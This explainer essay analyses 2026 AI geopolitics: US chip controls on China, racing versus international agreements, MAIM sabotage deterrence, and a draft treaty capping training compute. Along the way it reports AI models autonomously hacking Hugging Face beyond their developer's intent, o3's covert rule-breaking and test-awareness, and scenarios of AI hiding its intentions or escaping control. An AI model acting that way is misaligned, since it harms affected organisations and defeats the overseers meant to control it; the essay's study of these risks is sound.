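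Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad. In May, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, confirmed that exporters still needed licences to supply advanced chips to companies with Chinese headquarters. A rule that took effect on 19 November targeted these rentals. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing controls through data centres in third countries.

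*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned by a parent company there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than the many thousands of chips that a frontier training run needs.

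Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several linked sites, because the rule counts linked sites as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US.

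It is too early to measure the effects. A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Z.ai had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5. One source blamed this partly on American companies' defences against distillation, and thought the new rule could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Both companies have an interest in how Washington sees the controls, so their forecasts may be biased.

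Moonshot's forecast can be used to estimate how the rule might affect America's lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about 52 days behind the American frontier when it first went on sale. If every new Kimi model came equally close, and no other Chinese company did better, the Chinese lag would average a little under five months with a release every six months, and a little under eight with one a year. If the forecast is right, a complete cutoff would therefore add about three months to the average lead, which would be useful but too little for twelve months of safety work.

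Chinese developers can also get around the controls. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that distillation could weaken them, because it lets Chinese developers build on American models instead of doing all the work on their own chips. American companies are now trying to block distillation too, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reports that these efforts and the controls together threaten methods Chinese developers have long relied on. Scarcity also encourages efficiency. Z.ai responded to its delay by releasing GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like models about three or four times its size.

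Amodei calls chip controls perhaps the most important single step available. China is several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and he thinks those years will decide who builds powerful AI. His company competes with the Chinese developers that the controls slow down, though that doesn't make him wrong. Marsh is less sure, and reports that opinions within the AI Futures Project differ. A bigger American lead may get China to negotiate if the US wants an agreement and China is stalling, but if China already wants an agreement, the lead may convince the US that it doesn't need one.

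### Does trying to win start the race?

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for AI safety, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the coalition strategy defeats itself and is against America's own security interests, whatever one's ethical or political views. The US gives China a reason to race by announcing that it intends to win. Tegmark calls the contest a suicide race because, if nobody knows how to control AGI, both sides lose as soon as either one builds it. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner is better off than the loser.

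Chinese companies were training frontier models before anyone proposed a coalition against them, and a US that stopped competing might lose. That is a good argument for racing hard if the only alternative is racing gently, but Tegmark proposes a third option, in which both countries ban AI that its developers can't show to be controllable, each for its own protection, and keep building powerful tools that they can control.

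For a rough calculation, suppose that a controlled AGI belonging to the democracies is worth 1, and that a Chinese victory or an uncontrolled AGI is worth 0. If the democracies race gently, they have a 50% chance of winning and a 90% chance of keeping control, which gives an expected value of 0.45. Racing hard raises their chance of winning to 80%, so it is better as long as the chance of keeping control stays above 56%. But if both sides could agree not to build AGI, and that outcome were worth 0.7, racing hard would be better only if the chance of keeping control stayed above 87.5%.

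Amodei and Tegmark therefore disagree about how likely developers are to keep control of AGI and about whether China would hold back. Amodei is sceptical about most kinds of international cooperation on AI. Someone who fears permanent dictatorship more than loss of control may still side with Amodei. However, an AGI can serve a dictator only if the dictator can control it, so the harder alignment is, the less it matters who wins.

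How a race would end is also unclear. Marsh sees four possible outcomes once the US has committed to racing. The US could use controlled AI to impose its will on China and everyone else. It could hand control to more powerful AI that might be misaligned. China could see either of these coming and escalate, perhaps to a world war. Or the two countries could make a deal, but with more at stake, less trust, and years' worth of extra chips to account for. If a deal is the best of these outcomes, there is a good case for seeking one before racing.

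### Sabotage and attack

A leading state's rivals could try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage any project that seemed about to give a rival a decisive advantage. The sabotage would probably begin with cyberattacks and could go as far as missile strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They want to make it more stable, for example by having governments say in advance how they would respond.

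When would a rival attack? Suppose it values its independence at 100, and d is the chance that the leader's project will end that independence. An attack has a chance s of stopping the project, and retaliation would cost the rival K. Attacking is worthwhile if

s × d × 100 > K.

With s = 0.6, d = 0.8 and K = 30, the left side is 48 and the rival attacks. If the leader could convince the rival that d was only 0.4, the left side would fall to 24 and the rival would hold back. Protecting the data centres well enough to halve s would have the same effect. But a rival that knew this protection was coming would have a reason to attack before it was in place.

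A longer lead gives the leader more time for safety but probably also raises d. Amodei suspects that powerful AI might be able to find and destroy nuclear submarines. If the US believes this, China's leaders may believe it too. A leader that wants to use its lead safely therefore has to reassure its rivals when it least needs their consent. Offering to share the benefits would help if the rivals believed the offer.

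Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a plan for having no single leader, since it is meant to keep every state from reaching AGI. Its stability depends on how well each state can monitor and sabotage its rivals' projects. Barnett and Scher note that security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the project. This may be possible only while training takes thousands of chips in large buildings. Each additional state capable of sabotage would also make an attack based on a false alarm more likely.

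### Who controls the winner?

Even if the leader has enough time, avoids a war and builds an AGI that does what it is told, the people who control it could misuse it. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat and democracies with advanced AI second, and he also lists AI companies like his own. Democracies are normally protected because a coup or a campaign of repression needs the cooperation of many people. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could command an army of drones without that cooperation.

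Forethought's note describes several ways merging the Western projects would make this worse. Competing companies sell their best models because their rivals do, while a monopoly could keep its best model for itself. Fewer experts outside the project would be able to recognise abuse, or notice that somebody had secretly trained the AI to be loyal to them. A single project would also work more closely with the White House, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

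Barnett and Scher rate a national project against today's light regulation, deterrence by sabotage, and the halt they favour. Their ratings, which are their own judgements, show a similar trade-off.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
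| Deterrence by sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

On these ratings, moving from several American companies to one national project makes misuse by terrorists and criminals less likely, but war and tyranny more likely. Supporters would dispute the "high" rating for loss of control, since the lead is meant to reduce that risk. The rating makes more sense if the lead proves too short.

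Supporters of a single project can offer safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. Amodei suggests giving a court or legal panel an off switch for autonomous weapons and banning their use at home. Marsh proposes a joint committee of Congress that could summon laboratory leaders and see secret information. Marsh also thinks the US is fairly resistant to coups and that much of the danger comes from company leaders acting in secret, a danger that a government project might reduce.

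Forethought doubts that a single project's safeguards would last. A government can drop a policy, whereas competitors restrain each other because they want to survive. It is hard to name anyone who could force a project with overwhelming power to keep obeying its own rules. A race with China would also give the project's leaders a ready excuse for secrecy.

Another reason to want more than one project is that rivals can catch each other's mistakes. Rival laboratories test each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors. If all the best researchers work for one project, they share its assumptions and its boss, and a warning from outside is easier to dismiss as ignorant. But outside testers could check a project's models without building their own. Several independent testers could each have the power to delay a release, as Britain did in the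 example where the US needed its consent. They would need access to the models, and they would have to employ people good enough to understand them, whom a national project would probably also try to hire.

Forethought's best guess is that merging Western AGI projects into one would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but Forethought stresses how uncertain this is. It thinks governments could feasibly limit the worst effects of racing between Western companies, in which case a merger would add little safety. If governments don't do so, the alternative is an unregulated race, and a single project looks considerably better. The effect on competition with China is just as uncertain. Combining American chips could widen the lead over China, but China might merge its own companies in response, and pausing a project created to beat China might be politically impossible.

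### Outcompeting or merging

Several actors can become one in two ways. The leader can outcompete the others and then prevent them from continuing, or they can merge into a joint project so that none has a rival to fear. Amodei's coalition would combine the two by bringing allies together and outcompeting everyone else until they joined.

The US was a single leader once before, from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Early in that period, it proposed merging atomic programs under an international authority. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended that this authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. They thought inspectors alone could not make a ban work while countries ran such plants themselves. In June, Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations, which added swift punishment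 for violators that no country could veto.

The two sides disagreed about whether international control or disarmament should come first. Under the Baruch Plan, the US would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working, so the Soviet Union would have to open its territory while the US still had a monopoly. Five days after the US presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying all existing ones before setting up any system of control. The Soviet Union also expected America's friends to outvote it in the new control authority. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American approach, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

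America's lead in nuclear weapons lasted four years, far longer than its lead in AI today. It didn't produce an agreement, and the US didn't use it to stop the Soviet programme by force. Stalin was already building a bomb and may never have intended to accept foreign control, so a fairer offer might have failed too. The problem of who goes first would return with AGI. China would have to reveal its data centres before it received a share of the leading model, or the US would have to share the model before it knew what China had. Exchanging a little at a time would reduce the risk to each side, but it would be slow.

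A joint project is easier among allies than between rivals. In 1964 the US and its partners set up Intelsat to run communications satellites, and the American member began with 61% of the votes. Other countries joined because they got access to a system they couldn't have built alone. But the Soviet Union stayed out and founded a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971. An AGI project on this model could unite America's allies, but it probably wouldn't turn two rivals into a single actor.

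Several recent designs apply these ideas to AGI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Haydn Belfield has suggested an American-led project for allies, which is closer to Intelsat. Under his plan, an international agency would evaluate models, and a separate agreement would supply the best chips only to countries that accepted strict oversight.

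*An international project to develop AGI*, the most specific contribution to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), includes a draft treaty in plain English. The paper tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable, but concedes that the details are almost certainly wrong. This is compatible with Forethought's doubts about a single Western project, because several governments with a real say could watch each other in ways that the branches of one government might not.

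A joint project that included both the US and China would remove most of the reasons to race or attack, which outcompeting China would not. It would also make decisions more slowly. If three members each independently misjudged 16% of models, and all three had to approve a stronger one, they would let through only 0.4% of dangerous models but block about 40% of safe ones. The members could accept those delays if nobody outside the project was close to AGI. A coalition with China three months behind it could lose its lead while it waited, so it would be under pressure to drop the unanimity rule.

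## Why might one or two careful decision-makers still not be enough?

Holding back gives careful builders time, but someone must still work out how to align AGI in that time, and everyone else must stay behind or hold back too. In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that neither would happen, so a world with only one or two careful builders would probably still end in disaster. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports his political premises better than his technical ones, which nobody can fully test yet.

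### From the first builder to the fourth

Yudkowsky imagines an AGI that becomes more capable when its owner gives it more computing power. He expects a long period in which developers can build such a system but can't align it well enough to run it at full power without killing everyone. A builder who understands this can run it at low power or leave it off.

Other groups will be close behind, however. He expects the next one to build AGI between three months and two years after the first.

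The first group could try to use its AGI to stop the others, but an AGI strong enough for that would have to do things people can't check. His example is designing microscopic machines out of proteins. No human can look at the DNA sequence for an unfamiliar protein and reliably predict all the effects of making it, so the developers would have to trust the AGI before they used its designs. He thinks making an AGI that trustworthy would take longer than the two years available.

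Governments could stop the later groups instead, but he doesn't expect them to risk nuclear war to do it. He concludes that even if the first three groups hold back, the technology will keep spreading and a fourth will run it at full power. In 2021, he thought many developers were eager to build an AGI that he would call unaligned, because they thought it would be exciting or profitable and didn't expect it to destroy the world.

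In one of his scenarios, Chinese, Russian and French spies each steal a copy of the code. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France gives it to three French companies, and everybody dies.

| Premise | Technology or politics? |
|---|---|
| Developers can build a deadly AGI before they can align it | Technology |
| Aligning an AGI strong enough to stop other builders takes more than two years | Technology |
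| The next builder arrives within three months to two years | Both, since secrecy and theft affect the timing |
| Governments won't use enough force to stop later builders | Politics |
| At least one later builder will run its AGI at full power | Politics |

Yudkowsky calls the problem technical, although nearly half of his argument is about politics. One participant in the discussion objected that humanity's inability to agree not to build AGI sounded like a coordination problem. Yudkowsky replied that he was judging the difficulty against levels of coordination that might plausibly happen, and that at those levels the problem was technical. The label therefore depends on how much governments could change, and someone who expects more of them than he does will see coordination as another possible solution.

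His estimate of the gap between builders has held up well. The published gaps between the best American and Chinese models are three to eight months, which is within his range, and the leading American companies are even closer together. He was less accurate about the technology. He thought language models like GPT-3 wouldn't scale up to AGI, and that an AGI would look more like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The most capable systems of 2026 are language models, though developers now also train them by trial and error, as DeepMind trained MuZero. His mistake is a reason to be less confident in his technical premises, but it doesn't refute them.

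He thought some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and he was mostly pessimistic about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond these first builders. He added that such pessimism can be self-fulfilling, and that a year's delay is worth having even if disaster follows.

### Multiplying three chances

Suppose survival requires three things. Every actor able to build AGI has to hold back, researchers have to solve alignment in the time this gains, and no newcomer can build AGI first. If n actors each hold back with probability r, the chance of a technical solution is t, and the chance that no newcomer spoils it is k, then the chance of survival is

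rⁿ × t × k.

Let r be 0.9, t be 0.5 and, for now, k be 1. The chance of survival is about 0.36 with three actors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5) and 0.45 with one. Going from three actors to one therefore raises the chance by only about nine percentage points. Even if the one remaining actor were certain to hold back, the chance would be only 0.5, because the technical problem would remain.

| Chance of a technical solution | Survival with three actors | Survival with one actor |
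|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 5% |
| 50% | 36% | 45% |
| 95% | 69% | 86% |

Someone as pessimistic about alignment as Yudkowsky has little reason to care how many actors can build AGI, but someone who expects researchers to solve alignment has much more reason to want fewer.

Newcomers can make the number of careful actors matter even less. Suppose a new builder has only a 20% chance of holding back. The chance that every actor holds back is then 18% if there was one careful actor before it, and 15% if there were three.

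The number of actors matters more if each is less reliable. With r at 0.5 and no newcomers, going from three actors to one raises the chance of survival from 6% to 25%.

It also matters more if the actors have to hold back for years. Suppose that each year every actor again has a 0.9 chance of holding back, and that in any year when they all do, researchers have a chance s of solving alignment. If R is the chance that all the actors hold back for a year, the chance that the solution comes before somebody breaks ranks is

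Rs/(1 − R(1 − s)).

With s at 10%, the chance of survival is 47% with one actor and 21% with three, so having one actor instead of three more than doubles it. With s at 1%, the chances are 8% and 3%. The simple product therefore understates how much the number of actors would matter if safety research took many years. But one careful actor still isn't enough if the research goes slowly.

Multiplying probabilities like this can also make survival look less likely than it is. Yudkowsky has warned elsewhere that people can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a middling chance. The steps here may well be correlated, since governments frightened enough to hold back would probably also pay for safety research and try to stop newcomers. The calculation also leaves out other ways to survive, such as an AGI that turns out to be safe even though its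 builders rushed.

### One state, many decisions

The figure for a single actor applies to a state only if the state makes its decisions as one actor, which the US didn't do in 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other on 12 September. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

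Amodei's plan, the most detailed, would give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops so that they could watch a laboratory's safety work. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this, but some other technology leaders objected to the suggestion that they couldn't ensure safety on their own.

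Seventeen days after the laboratories' endorsements, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Duball describes the one-page agreement's four parts in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems. Outside evaluators will assess the companies, and an independent committee of each company's board will review reports on its controls.

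The agreement doesn't require anyone to slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Amodei called it only a start, while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

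The details are now a little firmer. On 3 December the companies agreed that by the end of the month they would set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors, and that by 31 January 2027 they would have minimum standards for their internal controls. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

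These measures may catch some dangerous behaviour, but they leave six companies to decide separately how fast to go. If each has a 90% chance of holding back, there is a 53% chance that all six do. With a 50% chance of a technical solution, the chance of survival is 27%, compared with 36% for three states that each make a single decision. Leaving out Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, raises the chance of survival only to 30%. Neither Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, nor any Chinese company has signed.

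A government could make the companies behave more like one actor. If the federal government stopped four out of every five attempts to go ahead, the chance that none of the six companies went ahead would rise from 53% to 89%, almost as high as the 90% for one careful company. But the government would need the legal power to do this and the will to use it. In September Trump opposed federal legislation and, as Duball reports, Congress was at an impasse. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called agreement "elusive". State legislatures were passing their own laws, mostly on narrower subjects such as chatbots.

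Companies are divided internally too, so a laboratory that employs careful people can still make a careless decision. On the day of the Accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Duball's summary, emails seen by the newspaper show executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

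Counting decision-makers also misses the risk that an AI will cause harm without anyone deciding that it should. Nobody at OpenAI had to decide to attack Hugging Face for the hack to happen, because the models went beyond what their developer intended. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the hack argue that its autonomous nature is no defence for OpenAI. Anthropic has warned potential investors that errors, misalignment or security flaws in its own autonomous models could cause real-world harm.

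A company that has decided not to release a dangerous model may still lose control of it during testing. Suppose each of the six companies independently has a 0.9 probability of holding back and, if it holds back, a 0.95 probability of keeping its models contained. The chance that all six hold back is 53%, and the chance that all six also keep their models contained is 39%. Fewer companies would mean fewer chances for such an accident, but even a single very careful company would have to run some tests and so take some risk.

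Keeping a company's secrets also depends on everyone who knows them. Yudkowsky worried about supposedly internal ideas that 150 people knew. If each of them had a 1% chance of letting something important slip, the chance of at least one leak would be 78%. He wanted laboratories to let researchers work in small closed groups and earn promotions without publishing, because every published advance shortens the time until the next group builds AGI.

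### What would the extra time achieve?

Yudkowsky doubted that researchers could use the time gained to solve alignment, which is the most direct reply to his argument. When a participant suggested stirring up public fear of AGI research, Yudkowsky wondered whether that would gain three months or two years, and what purpose the delay would serve if everyone died afterwards. He thought most safety research in 2021 was useless for superintelligence and that more money would mainly pay for more research of that kind.

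Research since then has produced methods that work on existing models. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that a new form of training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was in a test, so some of the improvement might not carry over to ordinary use. It is also unclear whether the method would work on a much stronger model.

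If developers pause before building dangerously capable models, safety researchers can experiment only on the weaker models that already exist. Yudkowsky expects lessons from those models to fail on stronger ones, while his critics expect many of those lessons to carry over. A long pause would therefore help most if the critics are right.

People could also use the time for something other than alignment research. One participant in *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* suggests improving human intelligence or copying human minds into computers, which might eventually produce better researchers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute finds these ideas relatively hopeful but doubts that many more people would work on them just because they had more time.

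Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is more hopeful about coordination than Yudkowsky was. In an interview introduced by Rodriguez, he says he expects an AI takeover and human extinction by default. But he sees roughly a 25–30% chance of a better future, in which states reach an agreement, use special hardware to verify compliance, and decide democratically what values superintelligent AIs should have. He evidently thinks the time gained by an agreement could be useful. Still, his estimate makes survival less likely than not, and the future he describes requires much more than one or two careful builders.

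### Could aligned AI stop the others?

If one careful project aligned its AGI, it might be able to protect everybody else. A participant in Yudkowsky's discussion pointed out that hardly anyone wants an unaligned AGI for its own sake. Most builders want profits or other benefits, which the first project could offer them without the danger. It could also use its AGI to help stop anyone who refused. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could align a sufficiently powerful AGI in time.

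How powerful a protective AI has to be depends on what other tools are available. Yudkowsky had in mind an AGI that could protect the world almost on its own. But governments already have satellites, spies, inspectors and control over chip exports. A weaker AI might still help them find hidden data centres or keep thieves away from model weights. Suppose a newcomer appears every year for five years. If governments have an 80% chance of stopping each one, they have a 33% chance of stopping all five. If AI raised the chance of stopping each one to 95%, the chance of stopping all five would be 77%.

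Models in 2026 had some of the skills needed for enforcement by hacking. Researchers had used an open-weight Chinese model to build working attacks on Firefox, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. But enforcement by hacking requires an AI that attacks computers when, and only when, its government wants it to. The attack on Hugging Face shows that models gained the ability to hack before developers could reliably control it. Using AI to search satellite images would be much safer, but it wouldn't stop a state that was willing to be caught.

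Another possibility is to have AI systems prove that their work is safe. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who took part in the discussion, saw mathematical proof as the most powerful tool for constraining intelligent systems. A fairly simple program can check a proof even if a far more capable AI wrote it. People would then not have to judge a superintelligence's arguments, which Yudkowsky considers hopeless because the superintelligence could fool them. But people would still have to define "safe" correctly, and a proof about a program may rest on false assumptions about the world it runs in.

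### Do warnings change what governments do?

Yudkowsky's political premises could prove false if governments became frightened enough. Ngo argued in 2021 that the case for working on alignment would get much stronger as people saw more compelling examples of misalignment. He thought governments and wider society would probably put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into fighting COVID. But he ended the debate less optimistic than he began, because he concluded that the most useful measures would take more effort than that.

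Events in 2026 partly tested whether one or two careful decision-makers are enough. After Anthropic built its Mythos model, the White House considered setting up a working group that could oversee the testing of powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, called Mythos a wake-up call in a statement published in *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026). The institute's Anthony Aguirre saw the White House's move as an admission that large technology companies can't regulate themselves.

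The order that followed was voluntary. Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the text. He said the US was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). He later signed an order without a ceremony. When the heads of the laboratories called for a slowdown in September, after the Hugging Face attack, Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. Less than three weeks later he presided over the Accord, which was also voluntary.

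Warnings led competing companies to accept outside auditors and a reluctant president to hold meetings about safety, sooner than a sceptic might have expected. But they hadn't led the US to set a binding limit on how capable a model could be, which is the response that would count against Yudkowsky's argument. A more harmful incident might make a government willing to set stricter rules, but it might also come later, when there was less time to use them.

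Fear of AI can also push governments to race to build AGI. Yudkowsky predicted that officials might treat public alarm about AI as a reason to build their own AGI first. Trump's concern for the American lead is at least consistent with this. Even Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slowing down, said after signing the Accord that everyone needed to work together to "win safely".

### If alignment is easier than Yudkowsky thinks

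Several participants in the 2021 discussion thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the technical problem. One argued that an AI inclined to manipulate people would show signs of it while still fairly weak, and that its designers would probably notice and correct it. Yudkowsky answered that a correction made at a safe level of ability might stop working once the AI became dangerously capable. He added that a very capable AI might hide what it was doing, and that developers couldn't learn from a failure that killed them.

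The attack on Hugging Face was a clear warning from a system too weak to cause a global disaster, as the optimist expected. But the optimist also expected developers to pay attention, and OpenAI had reportedly ignored its staff's concerns beforehand. The incident can't show whether developers will get similar warnings from an AI that can hide its intentions.

Experts disagree widely about how likely a disaster is. In the surveys that Roussel and colleagues' race model draws on, about half or more of the AI researchers put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 10%, but Kokotajlo considers disaster the default outcome.

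To adjust the three-part product for the possibility that alignment is easier, suppose an AGI built without restraint still has a 30% chance of being safe. With three actors, at least one goes ahead 27% of the time, and counting the cases where this turns out safe raises the chance of survival by 8 percentage points, to 45%. With one actor, the chance rises by 3 points, to 48%. The advantage of having one actor instead of three falls from nine points to three. If building without restraint were as safe as waiting, the advantage would disappear.

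The number of careful decision-makers matters most if alignment is too hard to solve in a rush but could be solved with a few more years. If it would take decades, one or two careful builders could delay a disaster but probably not prevent it. Only a halt that also applied to the less careful builders would be enough.

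## How many states must an agreement include?

A lasting halt would probably need the US and China as founders and a few chip-supplying states as early members. Nearly every other country would have to join later or do without advanced chips. Even countries that can't build AGI themselves matter, because a developer could move there to escape the rules.

### Builders, suppliers and hosts

Only the US and China are close to being able to build AGI, so a halt that left out either would let a leading developer continue. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expect another developer to catch up in a couple of years.

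A few states supply equipment or chips that anyone building AGI needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make about 90% of the most advanced processors. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. None of these countries is likely to build AGI first, but each could delay everyone who is trying to.

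Far more states could host a hidden or relocated project. A host needs electricity, chips and a government willing to ignore the project, but not its own researchers. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

Some of these states would give up much more than others by joining. The US and China would give up a technology that their companies are spending heavily to build, and the suppliers would lose sales. Most possible hosts would give up very little at first. But as more countries signed, developers would pay more to operate in the few that hadn't, so the last holdouts could be expensive to win over.

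### A draft treaty with two founders

A paper by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute includes the full text of a possible treaty. The treaty would postpone superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. It is also meant to stop development before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Another applies to groups of chips and uses Nvidia's H100 as its unit.

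| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | More than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Keeping linked chips at an unmonitored site | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Forbidden |

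The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict how much training would produce a dangerous model.

The limit of 16 H100 chips is also strict. The US rule of November 2026 on renting computing power to Chinese companies applies above roughly 760 H100s, nearly 50 times as many. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the limit by accident. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

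Larger secret sites are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000. At full speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass the forbidden level in 12 days. In a year they could perform about eight times as many operations as DeepSeek used for R1. The result probably wouldn't be superintelligent, since frontier developers already use far more computing power, but several such sites working together would be more worrying.

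Each country would have 120 days to find its larger groups of chips and move them to declared sites, where inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would monitor their use. Companies could keep ownership of their chips. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

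Limiting chips alone wouldn't work for long, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations would match a run of 10²⁴ today, without needing approval. The treaty therefore also bans research that makes AI more capable or reduces the computing power needed to train it. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable, though a small team with a new idea could still escape notice.

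The main limits haven't changed since the first version, from November 2025. A later version also limits the chips' total memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. This should make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small sites. The version that Scher and colleagues published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference omits the treaty text. It adds that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

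One of the treaty's assumptions is out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models didn't obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training. In late 2026, AI already writes much of the leading developers' code, so inspectors would probably also have to monitor what models are doing. Scher and colleagues expected this to be harder, and perhaps impossible.

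### Who would make the rules?

The US and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each could veto its decisions. Other powerful states might join it later. A technical body would run the inspections. In an emergency, its director could tighten or loosen the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can respond quickly. If each member had a 16% chance of blocking a needed change, the chance of a block would rise from 29% with two members to 58% with five. If every country had a veto, the limits would almost never change.

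Member countries outside the council would have reason to object. They would accept inspections under rules that Washington and Beijing could change without them, and American and Chinese companies would keep most of the world's best existing models. In return, these countries could buy chips and use them under supervision, while non-members couldn't buy them at all.

Taiwan is a special case because China claims it as its own territory and would object to its joining as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear plants. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect those plants under an agreement with the agency and the US.

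### What would happen to states that stayed out?

Members would refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines to make them. Non-members could still rent computing power from monitored data centres in member states, though members could cut off that access too. If a non-member started a dangerous project anyway, members would normally first try trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

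If those failed, any member could sabotage the project by hacking it, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The treaty calls these "protective actions" and forbids members to retaliate against them. A state that took one would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. It couldn't use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government.

The threat of attack might deter a small country, but Russia or India could respond with nuclear weapons. The treaty's provision for such attacks also covers members that cheat, so in principle it allows China to bomb an American data centre. The strongest states would therefore have to comply with the treaty mainly because they believed superintelligence would endanger them too. A broad agreement enforced by attacking holdouts could lower the risk of misalignment but raise the risk of war.

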